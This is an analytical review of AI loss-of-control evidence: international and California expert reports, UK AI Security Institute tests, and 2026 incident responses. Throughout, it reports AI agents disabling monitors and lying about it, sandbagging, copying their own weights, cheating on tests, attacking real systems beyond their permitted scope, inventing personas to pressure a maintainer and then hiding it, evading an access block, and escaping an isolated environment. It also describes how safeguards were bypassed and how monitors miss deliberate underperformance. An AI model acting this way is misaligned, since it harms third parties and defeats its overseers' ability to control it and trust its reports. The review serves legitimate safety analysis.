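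The January 2025 edition describes more experiments. In one, people under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to make them more convincing but less true, with invented quotations that the raters believed. This is a clear case of training that rewards the wrong thing, but the behaviour served only to raise the system's scores on summaries. Bengio and his team reported "modest" progress in the abilities needed to escape control, such as programming and hacking. They found mixed evidence on whether alignment gets easier or harder as models improve.

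By February 2026, researchers had seen language models undermine oversight in laboratory experiments. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system, then made false statements about it when questioned. Others scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their use. During one such test, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model included the question of whether to "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed". In another study, a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server.

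Like the blackmail experiment in the fictional company, these experiments don't show how often models would misbehave in ordinary use. The 2026 edition handles this well by listing three conditions for loss of control: the capability and disposition that DSIT named in 2023, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. A model that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Governments and companies can limit a system's access and permissions even while experts disagree about its disposition.

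The most worrying finding is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes that earn a good score without doing the task. Developers can penalise a model for this, but the model may then learn to hide the behaviour from its monitors. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until people are using the model.

The first two editions of the International AI Safety Report mention experts who consider loss of control likely. In the 2026 edition's summary of the subject, the more worried experts only think it likely enough to merit attention given how severe it would be. This change is surprising because the evidence for the relevant capabilities had become stronger in the meantime, and the report does not explain it. The difference may only be a result of summarising, since the 2026 edition also cites researchers who find human extinction plausible.

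All this concerns active loss of control. In January 2025 Bengio and his team wrote that passive loss of control had received "particularly limited study". The 2026 edition covers part of it under human autonomy, using evidence from ordinary workplaces. In one clinical study, doctors who had used AI to find tumours for several months became about 6 percent worse at finding them without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. These effects are first steps towards passive loss of control, though a society would have to lose far more skill before it could no longer take back control.

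### How far AI might advance by 2030

The first two editions described future progress as anything from slow to extremely rapid, but were more definite about compute. In January 2025 Bengio and his team calculated that, if trends continued, developers would train some models in 2026 with about 100 times the compute of the largest models of 2023. By 2030 the figure would be about 10,000 times, though nobody could say what abilities the extra compute would produce.

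For the 2026 edition, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) supplied four scenarios for 2030, each with a historical parallel:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. AI systems do some tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of help.
- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s. AI systems are useful assistants but learn new skills poorly.
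- Progress continues, like the doubling of computing power on chips every two years. AI systems complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020. AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and work towards broad goals on their own.

Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible but don't assign them probabilities. The scenarios are clearer than "slow to extremely rapid", but they cover just as wide a range. Systems in the first scenario could hardly sustain an escape from human control, while those in the last would have most of the abilities needed to do so.

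The same chapter does include some numerical forecasts. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. The typical AI specialist put the chance at 20 percent, and the typical superforecaster (a generalist with a good record of predictions) at 8 percent.

### What later events have overtaken

The writers of the 2026 edition considered evidence published before December 2025, and several of their statements were out of date within months.

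The forecasts for mathematics were the least accurate. Experts had estimated a 50 percent chance that models would solve 55 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75 percent by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in June, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain a gap of that size.

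Progress on longer tasks was also faster than the 2026 edition suggested. The report said that AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, with an 80 percent success rate, and that this length had doubled about every seven months. In May 2026 AISI put the recent doubling time at 4.2 months. If the length was 30 minutes in December 2025, it would reach about 80 minutes by October 2026 on the older trend (30 × 2^(10/7)) and about two and a half hours on the newer one (30 × 2^(10/4.2)). The first OECD scenario, in which rapid gains stop after 2025, already looks wrong about the date, though progress could still stall before 2030.

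The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made a more important finding out of date. The International AI Safety Report had stated that researchers saw only rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviours, in specific laboratory settings, and that models which tried them usually failed in basic ways or were caught. The break-in was not a loss of control by the report's definition, because OpenAI could still stop its agents, but the evidence no longer comes only from the laboratory.

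The warning about tests has aged much better. So has the admission that nobody knows how today's abilities and propensities will scale.

### Complaints about the tone

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, raised the only objections in the 2024 annex. He found the report's general tone "excessively negative" and thought it could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also wanted future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and to discuss human rights assessments.

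Seoighe's complaint does not fit the passages on loss of control very well. The report called the risk from existing systems negligible and pointed out that computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. His complaint fits the report as a whole better, since it sets out to describe risks and leaves the benefits to others. The next edition put more emphasis on human choice and warned that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism". The report has moved further from his other request, which will disappoint anyone who thinks that speculative dangers crowd out present ones. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and left the broader questions to other bodies, including a new United Nations panel.

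People who expect fast progress can complain that the report is too cautious, and they have good evidence from 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the report's forecasts, has since acknowledged that the typical expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Bengio had also underestimated it. After his team stopped writing on 5 December 2024, but before the report was published, OpenAI announced early results for o3. He added a note saying that the model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

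A review that requires broad agreement will usually be late when the facts change quickly, and it will tend to err toward cautious claims. It is therefore a poor early warning, but any worrying statement it does include deserves to be taken seriously.

### What a review can establish

The senior advisers to both full editions of the International AI Safety Report included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks many such claims are exaggerated. Neither necessarily endorses every line, but a text reviewed by so many critics shows what most researchers accept and what they dispute better than any interview or speech can. Most broadly accept that the models of 2025 could not have permanently escaped human control, but they disagree about whether future models will be able to, whether they will try, and whether people will give them the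 opportunity.

However, all three editions of the report describe what "some experts" believe about loss of control without giving the number of experts in each camp. The Gladstone report also leaves out these numbers.

Delay is a more serious weakness here than in most sciences. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the latest edition to 3 February, about two months after the cut-off for evidence, which is fast for a document of this size. The research the report cites is older. Its chart of how well models could copy themselves to other computers covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were no longer the best models when the writers finished. The 2024 criteria for choosing sources made this worse because they included a work's influence, and new research has had no time to become influential. The shorter updates of late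 2025 were a sensible response, since a team can revise a short document faster than a long one.

The International AI Safety Report also depends on what others choose to publish. Much of the research on biological and chemical weapons is classified, which the report gives as one reason why nobody could assess that risk comprehensively in public. Companies also withhold a great deal, and what they release may flatter them. The reference list marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see which claims rely on them. For the claim that leading models can recognise tests, the report cites five sources, two of which are documents by the developers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. This claim is fairly reliable, because the companies were reporting something inconvenient about their own products and outside evaluators had found the same. A company's statement that its model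 is harmless would need much more checking.

### California's panel and the lessons of tobacco

California's experts looked for ways to obtain the missing evidence from the companies. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and asked for expert advice on what the state should do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025. Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the work, and all their co-authors came from the same three institutions.

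The panel had no AI catastrophe to study, so it turned to the history of other industries. Tobacco companies knew from their own research that smoking was dangerous and publicly denied it for decades. Scientists at oil companies predicted global warming quite accurately while their employers cast doubt on it. The early designers of the internet paid little attention to security, and people have been fixing the resulting flaws ever since. The first two cases suggest that a company may know about a danger long before the public does, and the third suggests that early decisions are hard to reverse.

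Based on this history, Chayes and colleagues called for more transparency from developers, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. These measures make up for one another's weaknesses. If a company publishes a safety policy and ignores it, an employee with legal protection can say so. Incident reports cover failures that nobody intended to hide and that other companies could learn from. Whistleblower protection was needed, since Gladstone's sources would speak only anonymously in 2023 because they feared for their influence. California adopted a law on frontier AI later in 2025.

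The historical cases are good evidence that companies sometimes conceal what they know. They can't show how often, because people remember the industries that hid a real danger much better than the ones whose critics were wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also weaker for loss of control, because outsiders could count deaths from lung cancer and the companies had research that explained them. With a future AI system there are no deaths to count, and the developer may not know how it will behave either. Disclosure rules can reveal a failed test, a break-in or a weak safeguard, but not something the developer doesn't know.

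The two reviews also share contributors, so they are not fully independent. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, helped write all three editions of the international report, and his fellow lead writer Scott Singer worked on the 2026 edition. Three others on the California panel, Percy Liang, Dawn Song and Deborah Raji, had contributed to the first two editions. They are well qualified for both jobs, but the overlap makes agreement between the reviews weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups of experts.

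## Testing the models: results from government institutes

Governments can also test models directly, which may reveal dangers that developers haven't noticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

### From a task to a claim about the world

Because nobody can test a catastrophe directly, testers choose a task that represents part of one, measure how often a model succeeds, compare its score with people's scores, and then judge what the result means outside the laboratory.

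For example, a model that copied itself to computers around the world would be very hard to switch off. To rent those computers, it would have to get money and pass identity checks. Testers can build a simplified version of one of these steps and see how often a model completes it. If it succeeds six times out of ten, they know that it can do an easy version of that step, but not whether it would get past a real bank, manage the other steps, or ever try.

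Failure on a test is weaker evidence than success, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time. AISI once spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the software that connects the model to tools and organizes its work. The model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, even though the model itself hadn't changed. AISI also often lacks the means to train a model further, and it acknowledges that its results may understate what models can do.

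A successful test result can also mislead if the model cheated. AISI defines cheating as doing something forbidden or outside the task's scope to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests. A model that takes the answer from somewhere it was told not to look may be resourceful, but it hasn't demonstrated the skill the testers wanted to measure.

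Comparisons with people also need care. On AISI's written biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent, and the best models did up to 60 percent better. That increase is relative, so the top score was about 61 percent (0.38 × 1.6), not 98 percent. For hacking tasks, AISI rates difficulty by how long a human expert would need, and that time is an expert's estimate. If every estimate were double the true time, models would seem able to do tasks twice as long as they really can. The measured rate of progress would be unaffected, because multiplying every estimate by the same factor doesn't change how quickly the length doubles.

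### Good instructions and laboratory work

The difference between a test task and the danger it represents is clearest in biology. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to write one. If, hypothetically, 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, that group's odds would be 0.25 to 1. The AI group's odds would then be about 1.18 to 1, or a 54 percent chance, which is still a large effect.

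AISI graded such plans on a ten-point scale and checked some in a laboratory. But AI gave the 153 novices in the 2025 trial no clear advantage in completing the physical work. These results can both be right, because someone can have good instructions and still be unable to follow them.

AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence for uplift because diligent people may both ask more questions and work more carefully, so they might have done better than the others even without AI.

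### The parts of self-replication

Self-replication matters more directly to loss of control. AISI's RepliBench is a set of 20 tasks that test the abilities a model would need to spread across the internet. AISI used 11 of them to track progress. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

Each model attempted each task ten times. AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation were 40 percentage points, the standard error with 11 tasks would be 40 / √11, or about 12 points. A rise from 5 to 60 percent is much too large to be luck, but a gap of a few points between two models could easily be luck.

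The tasks cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new computers, and keeping access to them. The best models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled with the last two stages. This kind of weakness can be hard to see in an average score. A model that succeeded 90, 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time at the four stages would average 60 percent, but if the stages were independent and it had one attempt at each, its chance of completing all four would be about 4 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1). A model that could keep trying would do better, unless somebody noticed the failed attempts.

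AISI therefore thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages without being caught. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) likewise describes the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use". This is a fair reading of the 2025 evidence, which covers only models released by October of that year. The later stages, where the models were weak, deserve more attention than the average score, because a model that improved only in those stages could become much more dangerous while its average rose modestly.

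### Simulated attacks on company networks

Testers can avoid the problem of separate stages by having a model attempt a whole attack. AISI does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers. Models still did badly on them in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network.

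According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, this range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. By December AISI had moved on to a much harder range called Zero Energy. The table compares both with a third range, which simulates an industrial plant.

| Range | What the model attacks | Defences | Result |
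|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small company network with a planted 32-step route | Weak, with nobody responding to the attack | 6 of 10 attempts by the best model, May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, in 7 steps | Nobody responding to the attack | 3 of 10 attempts by the same model, May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route | Strong access controls and automatic protection, but nobody responding | 12 of 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |

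The results for the first two come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. If a model succeeds in six of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is about 26 to 88 percent. So it is unsurprising that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while the Help Net Security article reports three of ten.

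In April, AISI said the attack showed that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This caution was justified, since in July GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

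Two newer models solved Zero Energy every time they completed a run, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls a rapid advance since April. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have only a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher. But because all 12 runs used the same network, they are weaker evidence of how many other networks the model could break into.

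Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features. The network had automatic protection on each computer, but no security team and none of the cloud services that most organizations use. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

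Some of these conditions made the attack easier, but Peter Haigh of the NCSC pointed out that the network may still be more secure than those of many real companies. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI has removed one of the main doubts about its April result, that the defences were weak, but it hasn't yet shown what happens when people are actively defending the network.

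The low price is itself a worry, because an attacker who can afford a thousand attempts needs only a few to work. Public versions of these models have safeguards, but by the end of 2025 AISI had found ways around them in every system it had tested. The best safeguards still made a large difference. An expert took ten minutes to find a way past one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

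### The runs of July 2026

In these network tests, AISI told models to carry out an attack and measured whether they could. An accident in July 2026 provided evidence about what models might do without being told.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. As was then its usual practice, it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the internet connected so that the models could download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

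In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used software project and invented several people to pressure a real maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

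Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same problem, and later agents found and used what it had left. If one run can cause misbehaviour in the next, these rates are weaker evidence of how often each model usually misbehaves, and of how much the two differ, than rates from independent runs would be.

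AISI's mistakes also contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside the permitted network. OpenAI points out that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. But the instructions did not expressly forbid using the internet against other people. AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well wouldn't need to be told this. Some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

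None of this was a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and no agent attacked the institute's own systems. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident still weakens a reassuring finding from December 2025, when AISI had seen no model try to replicate itself or hide its abilities without being asked. Those are different behaviours, but by July an agent had deceived people, without being told to, in order to complete a task.

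### How GPT-6 Astra behaved in a simulation

AISI then recreated the situation safely in a simulated internet to measure how often it happened. It tested three OpenAI models, again with the filters against hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

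According to Help Net Security, AISI tightened the instruction to permit attacks only on a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. Vague wording therefore can't fully explain the result.

The comparison between models is harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A model that asks first is in one way easier to supervise, because a person could refuse. But no person had approved these attacks, and a developer that runs thousands of agents can't have a person answer every request.

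The 29.2 percent figure comes from a situation that AISI designed to resemble earlier incidents, so it does not show how often GPT-6 Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary tasks. The difference between the models is more informative, because all three faced the same kind of test. The newest and most capable model did worst, which is a reason to doubt that models automatically get safer as they become more capable.

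AISI added that tests based on past incidents can't find kinds of failure that no model has shown before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the absence of observed failures in the company's safety tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Models that recognise a test

According to AISI, the main weakness of the GPT-6 Astra result is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Models can infer a lot about their environment. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to hide identifying details. The agent still named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research history.

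If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a good score can be badly misleading. Suppose it recognises 80 percent of tests and misbehaves in 1 percent of those, but misbehaves 20 percent of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 4.8 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20), while users would face a rate of 20 percent.

The simulation could also have made GPT-6 Astra look worse than it is, rather than better. A model that recognises a hacking exercise might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, just as a person who would never rob a bank might do so in a video game. The July incident suggests that this possibility offers little reassurance, since a model that wrongly believes it is in an exercise can harm real people.

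AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that reasoned about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It found none, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This is good evidence that models were not openly planning to fail in 2025. It is weaker evidence that they never underperformed on purpose, because AISI had also found that models told to underperform could do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors.

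AISI has also tried using classifiers to detect deception from a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models but were less accurate with a larger model on a more complex task. Monitors also confused honest mistakes with deliberate ones, and models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, so the methods are weakest on the tasks where a dangerous ability would appear.

### What the United States tests

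The US institute has published much less about models that might escape control. According to AISI's list of its work, the US institute, which later became CAISI, joined AISI in late 2024 to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The software and AI development tests are relevant to loss of control because a model that can improve AI systems might be able to improve itself, but they don't show whether a model would resist correction.

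CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards. The American comparison models complied with 8 percent. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. These results are useful to people choosing a model or worried about criminal misuse, and they also serve the competition with China. They provide little evidence about whether any model would act against its own developer.

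More sensitive American testing is classified. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and other agencies to examine risks including nuclear and biological weapons and cyber attacks. The secrecy is justified, because attackers could learn from published questions about nuclear weapons which knowledge matters, and developers could train their models to pass the tests. But, as with intelligence assessments, outsiders can't check the results. The taskforce did not list loss of control among its subjects when it began.

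In 2026 the Trump administration added a voluntary arrangement for intelligence agencies to examine advanced models before release. These agencies know much more than a civilian institute about what hostile states are trying to do, so they are well placed to judge whether a model would help those states. Their expertise in judging whether a model would evade its developer is less obvious, and they barely discussed the subject in their 2026 threat assessment.

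AISI treats loss of control as a separate research area. It calls the possibility uncertain but says many experts take it seriously, and it has tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Most of the public evidence on loss of control from government tests therefore comes from Britain, though most of the models are American.

### Testing by permission

Neither institute can do much with a closed model unless its developer agrees. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The companies give it access over the internet, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards removed, which allows the most informative tests. A company that disliked the results could offer less access next time. The published results show no sign that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access, and the reports of July and September were embarrassing for both companies. But the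 public might not know if a developer had refused a test.

AISI has also changed how it reports results. It did not name the models in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, saying that it wanted to illustrate trends rather than compare developers. It reported that widely known methods could defeat the safeguards of some recent systems, but did not identify those systems. By 2026 AISI was publishing results under the models' names, which is far more useful to customers and puts more pressure on developers.

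The institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's consent because anyone can download them. They therefore have good access to Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which trail the best closed models, but they need permission to test those closed models, which are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities. A bad result for an open-weight model also comes too late to prevent its release, since the weights are already available.

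Even a developer that cooperates fully before release may have already used the model internally for months. AISI concluded from the July incidents that harm may come from capable agents working inside a research organization, not only from public misuse of a released model. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so an examination just before release would not have prevented it. Preventing it would have required government access while the developer was still training and testing the model, and the developer would have had to agree to that too.

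## Real incidents and emergency planning

When a model causes a problem inside the company building it, someone has to notice it, judge how serious it is, warn the people affected and stop the model. RAND Europe published a study of such emergencies, commissioned by the UK government, in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### RAND Europe's advice

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) defined loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Unlike the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, this one does not require that control be very hard to regain. Somani and colleagues called the risks "increasingly plausible" but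 focused less on their probability than on whether anyone was ready for them. They looked for gaps in the detection, escalation and containment stages of an emergency.

Detection depended mostly on developers, who tested models before release and monitored them afterwards, and few outsiders checked the results. Experts had not agreed which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. The study recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control, with criteria for recognizing it, improve the tests, and share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power.

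Companies' safety frameworks were inconsistent about escalating problems to people with the authority to act on them, and no clear threshold existed at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues wanted developers to write escalation procedures and practise them. They also wanted governments to consider mandatory incident reporting and to give employees of AI companies a protected way to raise concerns.

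They thought firewalls and malware detection were essential for containment but might not be enough, especially if a system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended preparing fast and flexible measures, and doing more research on what would work. According to the House of Lords Library, the Centre for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed making cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems running on their hardware, to give the companies a reason to find such systems and shut them down.

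Researchers have found it difficult to agree on a definition of loss of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI loss of control*, complained that even people who write about the subject at length do not first establish what control is. Others have tried to grade incidents instead. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts them by severity and persistence. Its mildest grade, "deviation", covers harm or inconvenience too small to meet the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. When it is impossible, a response comes too late, so he recommends investing beforehand in making society harder for an AI system to attack.

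A graded scale suits emergency planners better than a single definition. A single definition broad enough to catch early warnings would trigger far too many full-scale emergency responses, and narrowing it enough to prevent this would exclude those warnings.

### Exercises and national plans

Governments have begun to rehearse for AI emergencies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with AISI and the Quebec institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis. Such a discussion can show participants that nobody knows whom to call, but not whether an engineer could shut down a real system.

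China listed AI security incidents in its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) interprets this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That may be right, but the listing doesn't show how officials would respond or whether they had loss of control in mind. In Britain, DSIT set up a Central AI Risk Function in 2023 to coordinate work on AI risks, including loss of control.

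American researchers have pressed their government to prepare since at least 2024, when Gladstone called for contingency plans. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well federal agencies could detect and prepare for urgent AI threats, including loss of control, one of its three scenarios. It borrowed from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also must prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come.

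By November 2025 the position had not improved much, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found that a handful of companies still had most of the technical expertise and that the government was "playing catch-up". They considered the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 a solid start, but said it left open who had the authority to do what. They asked for contingency plans, regular exercises with the companies, and a standing procedure for reviewing incidents. They also wanted CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks, with enough money to do so. The president did not create a task force on the most advanced AI until October 2026, after the incidents it might have helped to manage.

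### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems Hugging Face uses to run its service. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had found a way to exchange messages. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test would be scored.

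Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so for several days Hugging Face knew more about the attack than OpenAI did. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert two weeks before the breach, but the company let the test continue. In RAND's terms, this was a failure of escalation. A written procedure and regular practice might prevent this kind of mistake, because an engineer on call would not have to decide alone whether an alert justified interrupting expensive work.

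### Ninety-two days in Australia

OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got round the block. It obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

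The response took far longer than the breach. Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026 show the delay almost hour by hour. The table uses the Australian dates given in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI dates the breach to 18 June because of the time difference.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
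| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| A government agency has the warning, but the prime minister's office does not | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, and possibly a little earlier. If it was earlier, the first stage was shorter and the second longer.

OpenAI emailed its warning at 2.42 am to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it about 35 hours later. After a weekend, they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September. Advisers to the minister responsible for the agency were briefed on 17 September, and her office told the prime minister's office two days later.

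Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said staff had written to technical people because they regarded the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI had known about the breach for weeks when Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026).

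### Would RAND's recommendations have helped?

Mandatory reporting would have shortened the second stage. If the law had required OpenAI to inform a named official within 48 hours of discovery, and the official had told the prime minister's office the same day, the office would have known on 14 August, 56 days after the breach instead of 92. However, a company that is still "validating" an incident, as OpenAI said it was, could claim that it had not discovered anything yet. Starting the 48 hours at the first reasonable suspicion would prevent this but cause some false alarms.

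A named official to call would have saved nine days at most. Such a contact also helps only if the company realizes it has something to report, and Marles's trip suggests that OpenAI did not see the breach as a matter for ministers.

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew anything had happened. Better monitoring can shorten that delay, but a reporting rule can't, because a company can't disclose what it hasn't found. Kwon told parliament that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm sounds when one uses the internet in a way it should not. When an agent hacked a system in New South Wales around the end of September, the company informed the state government within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, though one case is not much evidence.

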